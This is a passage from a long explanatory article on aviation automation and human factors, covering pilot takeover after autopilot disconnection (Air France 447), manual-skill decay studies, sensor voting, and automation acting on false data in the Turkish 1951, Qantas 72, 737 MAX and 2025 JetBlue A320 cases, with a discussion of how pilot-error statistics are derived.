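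This answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection for laboratory studies, where complacency makes testable predictions about where people look and when they will miss a failure. It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because someone who looks less than a colleague may still be looking as much as they should. It also gives little support for using the word "complacency" in accident reports, since cockpits do not normally record where pilots look. In the Sriwijaya case, the recorder had not captured the captain's voice either, according to The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*. The investigators could establish that the crew did not correct the thrust in time, but not whether the pilots had stopped looking at the engine instruments or had looked without taking in what they saw.

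## Can pilots take over when the automation disconnects?

Pilots can usually take over. They switch off the autopilot and land by hand on most flights, and many crews have coped when it disconnected without warning in cruise. The crew of Air France 447 did not, and 228 people died. Simulator studies show that airline pilots fly less accurately when they have had little recent practice, and that the thinking required to fly by hand gives them more trouble than moving the controls. Nobody has measured how much automation has weakened these skills over the years.

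### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for expecting takeovers to go badly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, but took some examples from cockpits. Her argument is roughly as follows, with a prediction at each step.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People keep the rest, which means watching the system and taking over when it fails. They should therefore get little practice at control, and most of it in difficult conditions.
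2. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how large a correction to make and when. Someone out of practice should over-correct, so that the system swings back and forth around its target.
3. People find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They should be slow to diagnose unusual faults, even faults they once studied.
4. Good decisions depend on an up-to-date picture of the situation, which takes time to build. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Someone who has to take over in seconds should act on very little information.
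5. Automation usually hands over because something has gone wrong. The person taking over then needs more skill than usual, but has less.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. A plant can often shut down when its automation fails, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. For such cases, Bainbridge suggested that operators practise a few manual responses until these become automatic, to give them time to think.

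Wiener and Curry (1980) had already raised similar concerns about airliners in *Flight-Deck Automation*. Instructors told them that pilots who used automation heavily were losing some of their flying skill. One training manager had doubled the en-route training for copilots who moved from the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 to the older Boeing 707, because even good ones had become passive after eight or nine months on the L-1011. These were instructors' impressions, and no accident investigation had yet blamed a loss of flying skill. The loss seemed reversible, since some instructors said they had solved the problem by asking copilots to fly without the automation for a while before changing aircraft.

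Wiener and Curry also worried about autopilots that disconnected too quietly. The crew of one Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet did not react to a disconnection until the aircraft was in a steep spiral, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. Modern autopilots sound an alarm when they disconnect, so pilots know at once that they have to fly, but they may not know why the autopilot disconnected.

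### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and the copilot in the right seat was flying. He had 2,936 flying hours, including 807 on the A330 and the similar A340. In the previous 30 days, he had flown 61 hours but made only one landing. The copilot in the left seat had 6,547 flying hours. The account below follows the official French investigation report, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

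An airliner's speed is calculated from the difference between two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small forward-facing tube, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the undisturbed air. That night, ice crystals probably entered the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. In one BEA example, this kind of blockage makes a correct reading of 272 knots drop to 97. Such blockages usually clear in a minute or two. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the authorities already knew that the probes could ice up but had not required airlines to replace them.

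The A330 has three separate speed systems, so its computers can normally reject a faulty reading by comparing it with the other two. When the readings disagreed too much, the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected. The fly-by-wire computers switched to a backup set of rules called alternate law, which replaces stall protection with a warning. The version in effect that night also changed how the aircraft responded to sideways movements of the stick.

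| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The right-seat copilot says he has the controls. The aircraft rolls right, and he moves the stick left and back. |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly, and again three seconds later. |
| 0:11 | The left-seat copilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. |
| 0:31 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots, after 29 seconds of false readings. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. |
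| 0:46 | The stall warning sounds again and continues. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. The stabilizer starts moving from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up. |
| About 1:05 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and then begins to fall. |
| 1:32 | The left-seat copilot takes control, but the right-seat copilot takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
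| 1:37 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, after 54 seconds. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 4:12 | The ground proximity warning sounds. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

Doing very little would have been safer. BEA simulated the flight up to the stall warning and found that, without pilot input, the aircraft would have banked gradually, but its pitch and height would have changed little. The climb slowed the aircraft. If we ignore thrust and drag, an aircraft that starts at 240 metres per second and climbs 610 metres (2,000 feet) slows to √(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 610), or about 214 metres per second, a loss of 11%. The thinner air lowers the displayed speed a little further. The recorded loss was about 50 knots.

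At that height, losing 50 knots was enough to set off the stall warning. In cruise, the angle at which the wing meets the air is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the warning. Each extra degree corresponds to a loss of about 25 knots, so the warning comes roughly 40 knots below cruising speed. Near the ground, where pilots do most of their hand-flying, a degree corresponds to only about 5 knots.

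### Why the pilot kept pulling

The BEA finds the first pull fairly easy to explain. The blocked probes also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so the pilot may have been trying to get back to his cruising level. He was already uneasy about the storm clouds ahead and had wanted to climb above them. The alarm startled him, and crews had little practice hand-flying at high altitude. He was also busy controlling the roll, moving the stick almost from one stop to the other, the kind of over-correction Bainbridge predicted.

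The reason he kept pulling is much less clear. The BEA suggests that he may have been concentrating on the roll, the speed or the fault messages, or acting on his earlier plan to climb. The flight director's bars also disappeared and reappeared several times. When they first reappeared, they were set to level off at the cruising altitude, but later they were set for a climb, first at 6,000 feet per minute and then at 1,400.

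The other copilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat before the long stall warning began. But neither copilot said the warning meant the plane was stalling. The autopilot disconnection alarm had been far more noticeable than the false speed readings that triggered it, so at first they did not know what had caused the problem.

The design of the stall warning then made the stall harder to recognise. The warning depends on sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air. To prevent false alarms, the computers ignore these sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. As Air France 447 fell, its wing angle went above 40 degrees and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which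 was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. The warning started ten more times before the end of the flight, and BEA linked two of those warnings to the pilot pulling the nose up.

### Crews who kept control

BEA studied thirteen other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and all thirteen crews kept the aircraft within safe limits. The aircraft's altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings. One crew had false readings for 3 minutes and 20 seconds continuously, compared with 29 seconds on Air France 447's left display.

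Most of these crews held the nose where it was or descended a little. Airbus had a short drill for unreliable speeds, to be done from memory, in which pilots set a known pitch and thrust so that they did not need the speed reading. BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had used it, and four had not correctly identified the problem. Taking over was therefore manageable for pilots who made small inputs, even when they did not understand the fault.

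Thirteen successes are too few to show that crews are reliable. If each crew had a one in ten chance of losing control, all thirteen would still keep control about a quarter of the time (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25). BEA also left out several other known cases for lack of data.

One case outside the thirteen came much closer to disaster. In 2003 the speed probes on a TAM A330 iced up at 36,000 feet, and both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed down so hard that the load reached −0.26 g, enough to float loose objects to the ceiling. They alternated between pulling up and pushing down for four minutes, but the height never changed by more than 600 feet. The pilot on Air France 447 was therefore not the only one to react first by pulling up, but the TAM crew, unlike his, lowered the nose when the stall warning sounded.

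### Does hand-flying fade?

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their handling of the controls had held up well, but they had forgotten much of the procedural and mental work, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that the armed forces face the same difficulty because soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

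Airline pilots do little of their flying by hand. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 of them to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence, although the pilots believed they were still highly skilled. This shows that pilots' opinions are a poor guide to their skill, but Gillen had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the study can't show whether their skills had declined.

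Comparisons between groups of pilots come closer to identifying a cause. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this kind in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. Veillette (1995) found that, when flying by hand, pilots used to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than pilots used to older cockpits. Ebbatson (2009) found that accuracy depended more on how much pilots had flown in the last few weeks than on their total hours.

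Haslbeck and colleagues then tested two groups at a large European airline who differed as much as possible in recent practice.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Outside the licence limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

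The pilots flew a 45-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, timed for the early morning. After an abandoned landing, the researchers disabled the autopilot, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand without a flight director. Chance could just about explain the difference between seven and two failures, since a gap at least that large would arise around 7% of the time if the groups were equally skilled. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in typical error, which was more than twice as large for the captains as for the other group, both sideways and vertically.

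The captains were also twenty years older on average, and they flew an A340, which weighs over four times as much as the first officers' A320. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots and comparing captains with first officers within both the long-haul and the short-haul fleet. A pilot's fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

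These studies are good evidence that practice maintains handling skill, but weaker evidence that automation erodes it. The short-haul pilots had automated cockpits too. Long-haul pilots make few landings mainly because their flights are long, and would make few even without an autopilot. Automation reduces practice further by taking over the flying between takeoff and landing, but only Veillette's study compared pilots by the level of automation they were used to. The size of the errors also matters, because a pilot who strays slightly too far from a radio beam has failed a licence standard but is usually in little danger of an accident.

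### The thinking tasks

Pilots flying by hand must control the aircraft while working out where they are, remembering what comes next and noticing when an instrument is wrong. Casner and colleagues tested these manual and cognitive skills in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying, but only two still practised it even occasionally with both the autopilot and flight director off.

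The pilots' handling was slightly rusty but mostly sound. On the arrival, they missed 5 of 48 altitude targets when flying by hand and 1 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could easily be chance. Their clearest weakness was controlling speed after abandoning a landing. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand while the autothrottle set the power, but 2 of 32 when they also set the power themselves. Partial automation may therefore have been harder to manage than none. The crew of Asiana 214 also got into trouble with partial automation at San Francisco.

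The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management system. Only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without a mistake. They had trouble keeping track of the flight, although they still remembered how to use the equipment, and all but one could tune a beacon. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum height.

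Casner and colleagues also gave every speed display in the cockpit the same false reading and switched off the messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually worked out what it was. But 15 also followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, the most important step, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning four or more times, and one set it off 13 times.

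The test was harder than a real flight because the other pilot in the simulator had orders not to help, but easier because the participants knew they were in an experiment. Like Gillen, the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they did not observe any forgetting, though it is a reasonable explanation for pilots who had all trained in radio navigation and never practised it.

Some pilots may keep these skills by closely following what the automation does. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With only 16 pilots, the true value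 of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It is also unclear whether inattention on past flights had weakened these pilots' skills or whether they were just less attentive during the test.

### When the emergency is a surprise

Startle is the body's quick reflex to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise comes from an event that doesn't fit what a person expected, and it can last much longer, until the person makes sense of the event. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, either can make pilots abandon procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind.

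In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that all airlines train for. The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when an emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Pilots in training know roughly what is coming, so they practise responding to an emergency but not recognising it.

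Air France 447 fits this finding. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings within the previous six months. But AVweb reports that they had no training in hand-flying with such readings at high altitude, and that night they never connected the loss of speed readings with the exercise. The 2014 experiment is also consistent with the finding, since pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the false readings no better than the other pilots.

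This also complicates Bainbridge's argument. If pilots' skills had only faded, practising the same manoeuvres should restore them. A pilot who can recover from a stall when asked but doesn't recognise one when it happens needs a different kind of practice.

### Why there is so little data

Airlines record nearly everything their aircraft do, but those records show little about how well pilots take over from the automation, because the autopilot does most of the flying and pilots usually choose to fly by hand when conditions are easy. Simulator checks are predictable, so they mainly show how well pilots do when they are prepared. Volunteers for experiments tend to be the more skilled pilots, so Haslbeck and colleagues chose nearly all their participants at random and had the airline put the experiment on the pilots' work schedules.

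Monitoring flight data might show how much pilots practice flying by hand, but it can also discourage that practice. In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots say they avoid flying by hand because a small deviation might trigger an alert in the airline's data. Most also think that simulator training alone is not enough. These are opinions, published by a company that serves the training industry, and Gillen's results give reason to be cautious about pilots' judgments of their own skill.

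The same article reports one measurement from real flights, in which 30% of pilots at a large airline overused the rudder, moving it back and forth, after the autopilot disconnected on approach. Bainbridge predicted this kind of swinging in operators who are out of practice. But without figures from the same airline's pilots in earlier years, or from pilots who fly by hand more often, the pilots could equally have learned the habit in training. Wiener and Curry asked in 1980 how quickly manual skills fade and how often pilots must practise to keep them. Answering that for airline pilots would require testing the same people repeatedly over several years, which none of these studies did.

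## What happens when the automation acts on false data?

Automation that receives a false measurement usually responds as its designers intended, but the response is wrong for the aircraft's actual situation. An autothrottle that receives a height of −8 feet cuts the power for landing, even if the aircraft is at 2,000 feet. Because the autothrottle is working, no fault message appears, and the crew has to work out what is wrong while flying the aircraft. In most of the cases below, the automation accepted the false data and acted on it, but on Air France 447 the computers detected the false speeds and disconnected the autopilot.

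Birgenair 301, a Boeing 757, crashed off the Dominican Republic in 1996 after its automation responded to a false airspeed reading. A blockage, probably an insect nest, had trapped air in the captain's Pitot probe. As the aircraft climbed, the outside pressure fell but the trapped pressure didn't, so the speed calculated from the difference between them kept rising. The autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, and the autothrottle reduced power. The crew got an overspeed warning and then a stall warning. The co-pilot's display was correct, but the pilots did not settle on which speed to trust before the aircraft stalled. All 189 people on board died.

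### Voting between sensors

A computer with only one sensor can reject an impossible reading, but it can't reject a false one that is plausible. Designers therefore install several sensors for each important measurement (redundancy) and have the computers compare their readings (voting).

Three sensors are enough to identify one that is wrong. Suppose they measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and read 2.2, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees. The average is 18.4 degrees, which would look like a stall. The median, or middle value, is 2.3, and one faulty sensor can't move it far, however large the error. Two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one, so the safest response is often to switch off the function that depends on them.

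Voting among sensors can greatly reduce how often automation acts on false data. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a false reading on any flight. With 35 million flights a year, a function that uses one sensor would act on false data about 350 times a year. The median of three sensors is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (1/100,000)², or three in ten billion, and would happen about once a century.

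This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but often they don't. Ice blocked several of Air France 447's speed probes at once. Sensors that fail in the same way can outvote a good one. In November 2008, water froze inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an A320 near Perpignan, France, and held them at almost the same value. The computers rejected the third sensor, the only one working. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection, which did not activate, and all seven people on board died.

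### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The autothrottle used the left one and switched to the right one only if the left one marked its reading as faulty. That day the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was correct, so the autopilot and autothrottle used different heights.

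Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called retard flare, which reduces the engines to idle. The mode requires a radio height below 27 feet, extended flaps and a few other conditions. The false reading met the height condition, and the crew met the rest when they extended the flaps and started down from 2,000 feet. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, and the aircraft slowed as the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the correct descent path.

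The loss of power looked normal at first because the aircraft had to lose both height and speed. Air traffic control had turned it towards the runway so late that it was above the descent path. The crew knew about the altimeter fault, because the captain's display showed −8 feet and a landing gear warning had sounded several times. But their manuals did not explain that this fault could affect the autothrottle. The only early sign that it had done so was the word RETARD on the mode display.

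About a minute and a half later, the stall warning shook the control columns at 460 feet. The speed had been below the 144-knot target for 24 seconds and was now 107 knots. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over at that moment, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots pushed them fully forward nine seconds after the warning began, but by then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover.

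Boeing had known about the problem for years. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which a false height had triggered retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because the crew would have enough warning to step in. In 2008 airlines reported two such activations in almost eight million flight hours. Those reports alone would have made the risk seem very small.

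Most of the underlying faults went unreported, however. Boeing later estimated that radio altimeters on this family of 737s gave a false height without a warning 456 times in 2008. Turkish Airlines crews had two similar incidents shortly before the accident and reported neither, because the fault did not recur on the way home and mechanics could not reproduce it. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Boeing should have recognised a safety problem in 2004 and warned pilots.

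Comparing the two altimeters' readings would probably have prevented the accident. From 2006, new 737s had software that blocked retard flare if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had a different make of autothrottle that could not run it. Tests after the crash showed that even the new software did not always block the mode. Investigators never found out why the altimeter read −8 feet. Its manufacturer suggested the signal might have passed from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground.

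### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched down twice while cruising off Western Australia. Its computers compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors, but false data still got through. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

Each sensor sent its data through a separate unit that also supplied speed and altitude. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, apparently because it labelled one measurement as another. The autopilot disconnected, and false stall and overspeed warnings sounded. The captain's speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, so he flew by the co-pilot's displays and the standby instruments, which were steady. Two minutes later, the nose dropped 8.4 degrees. Passengers without seat belts hit the ceiling. The captain pulled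 back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

For most measurements, the flight control computers used the median of the three units. They treated the angle of attack differently, because one sensor was on the left side of the aircraft and two were on the right. In a sideslip, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same direction and outvote the left one. The computers therefore followed these rules:

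1. Use the average of sensor 1 (left) and sensor 2 (right).
2. If either strays too far from the median of all three, ignore both and hold the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor stays wrong for more than one second, reject its unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, use the current average once without checking it, and then return to normal.

Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could pass through these rules. The first lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. The second was present when the hold ended, at the moment the computers took a value without checking it. With sensor 1 at 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 correctly at 2.3, the average was about 26 degrees. The stall protection and a related function then moved the elevator 10 degrees to push the nose down.

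Airbus had introduced this weakness while fixing another. The first version of the rules, which came from the A320, had no 1.2-second hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand sensors briefly gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus added the hold in response. Its engineers considered single spikes and concluded that no failure of one unit could cause a pitch-down, but they did not consider repeated spikes with this timing.

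The aircraft nevertheless met the safety rules. Regulators classify failures by their worst likely effect, and this one counted as "hazardous", the level below "catastrophic". Hazardous failures should happen no more than once in ten million flight hours, and this one happened once in 28 million. The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely because the functions that caused the pitch-down were restricted near the ground. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude.

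Airbus rewrote the rules, but nobody found out what triggered the spikes. Units of this type had produced them only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, and two of those cases involved the same unit. The ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip, but had too little evidence to confirm or rule it out.

### Why Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX

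The A330's designers had tried to filter out false data, but Boeing let the 737 MAX's automation move the stabilizer on the tail using unchecked data from one sensor.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with the fuel-efficient A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher. When the nose was high, the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which made it easier to raise the nose further. US rules don't allow the controls to become lighter in this way as an aircraft approaches a stall.

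Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. It worked only when the flaps were retracted and a pilot was flying by hand, with the autopilot off.

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high, and it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also needed help at low speed. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the load requirement, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high load. After that, a high angle-of-attack reading alone could trigger MCAS in normal flight. The MAX had two angle-of-attack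 sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", one level below "hazardous". It based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, by using the trim switches on the control wheel and, if necessary, turning off the stabilizer's electric motor. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.1 degrees in that time, less than half its limit.

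The assumption was optimistic for three reasons. Boeing's simulator tests left out the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude displays that a false angle of attack would also cause. The tests also covered only one activation, although MCAS could activate repeatedly. And because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, pilots had never heard of it and could not recognise it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

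The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The dispute matters more for the blame the report assigns than for its account of how MCAS worked, because accident investigators and the FAA also described how the system worked.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

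In October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a used angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly, so it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew turned off the electric trim and continued to Jakarta. The captain's report left out much of what had happened, and mechanics did not find the faulty sensor.

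The next morning, 29 October, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air 610. The stall warning began at takeoff, and MCAS started once the flaps were up. The captain used his trim switch to raise the nose, which stopped MCAS. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS started again because the sensor still showed a high angle.

If the pilot undoes only part of each MCAS movement, the aircraft gets further out of balance with every cycle. For example, if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back 1.5, the imbalance grows by one degree each time. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft roughly in balance, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

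The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on this aircraft because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update.

After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to stop a stabilizer that moves by itself, but the order did not mention MCAS. An internal FAA analysis estimated that as many as 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

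On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines 302 jumped to about 75 degrees soon after takeoff, while the right one stayed near 15. MCAS activated twice, and the crew turned off the electric trim, as the FAA's order directed. They then had to turn the stabilizer with a hand wheel. But the engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to move. The pilots turned the electric trim back on and raised the nose briefly, and MCAS activated once more. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

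The pilots on the flight before Lion Air 610 used a procedure that stopped MCAS, but the same procedure failed on Ethiopian 302, when the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying too fast. Investigators have disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew's control of their speed contributed to the crash.

### Grounding and redesign

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the US followed two days later. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The main changes were as follows.

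| | MCAS before the grounding | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | One | Both |
| If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | MCAS can still act | MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight |
| Repeated activation | Yes, while the measured angle stays high | Once each time the angle becomes high |
| Strength | Could overpower the control column | Pilots can always counter it with the column |
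| Pilot training | Did not mention MCAS | Includes MCAS in a simulator |

Pilots now lose MCAS if one sensor fails, but they rarely need it, whereas an unwanted activation can be fatal. MCAS can now activate falsely only if both sensors are wrong in a similar way, and the effects would be smaller than before. With two sensors, the MAX still cannot identify a faulty one by majority vote, as an aircraft with three can. European regulators got Boeing to commit to developing a third source of angle-of-attack data.

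Boeing and the FAA said the original MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed. The A330 off Australia had also complied, but its failure was far rarer and less severe. The MAX had two fatal crashes in its first two years of service, and its "major" rating relied on an assumption about pilots that proved wrong.

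### The A320 pitch-down of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds.

The elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the A320's main control surfaces, were suspected. The aircraft has two so one can take over from the other. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that JetBlue's mechanics replaced the second one before the aircraft returned to service.

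On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace a recent version of the ELAC, L104, with an earlier one because, it said, intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer. A charged particle that hits a memory chip can change a 0 to a 1, corrupting the stored value. Comparing sensors does not protect against this, because the error arises after the measurement. The computer itself has to detect or tolerate the corrupted value.

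EASA made the correction compulsory the same day, and the FAA followed. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports EASA's warning that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only a return to the earlier software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

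The cause remains unsettled. The NTSB reports that Airbus identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, and does not mention radiation. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, cites preliminary information from the US that the pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. Corrupted data in one computer could have caused the switch, but if switching alone can move the elevator, the pitch-down may not have involved corrupted data.

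Passengers have sued JetBlue and Airbus, and their lawyers favour the second possibility. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their allegation, still untested, that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during ELAC switches. The correction does not settle the matter either, because if such pitch-downs are very rare, months without another would be likely anyway. The NTSB's investigation was still open in January 2026, when *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* reproduced its account. Investigators had examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, in France, and sent other parts from the aircraft to their makers for testing.

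## Why are these accidents blamed on pilot error, and is that right?

Pilots are usually the last people who could have prevented an accident, so nearly every investigation finds something they could have done differently. That finding is often accurate, but it doesn't show that another crew would have done better, or that flying would be safer without pilots. Judging by what comparable crews did in similar situations, pilot error explains little of the two 737 MAX crashes, part of Asiana 214, and rather more of Air France 447. A French court has nevertheless convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the Air France 447 crash.

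### Where the 70 to 80% comes from

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000), a report for the FAA, said that human error had been "implicated in 70 to 80% of all civil and military aviation accidents". This is weaker than the common claim that pilot error causes 70 to 80% of accidents. Human error includes mistakes by mechanics, controllers and anyone else involved, and an error is "implicated" if it played any part, even a minor one. The figure also covers military and private flying, not just airlines.

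Writers often cite a 1996 paper by the same two researchers for a similar range, 60 to 80%. That paper studied US Navy aircraft mishaps from 1977 to 1992. The share for airlines alone can be much lower. Baker and colleagues found pilot error in fewer than half of US airline mishaps. Many of those mishaps caused no deaths, though, and the share among fatal crashes may be higher.

A single accident can also count towards several of these percentages, because most accidents need several things to go wrong. Suppose that out of ten accidents, eight involved human error, six involved poor design and five involved bad weather. Human error then contributed to 80% of the accidents, but design contributed to 60% and weather to 50%, not just to the remaining 20%. Lion Air 610 would count as a human-error accident even if its pilots had flown perfectly, because a repair shop had calibrated the sensor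 wrongly.

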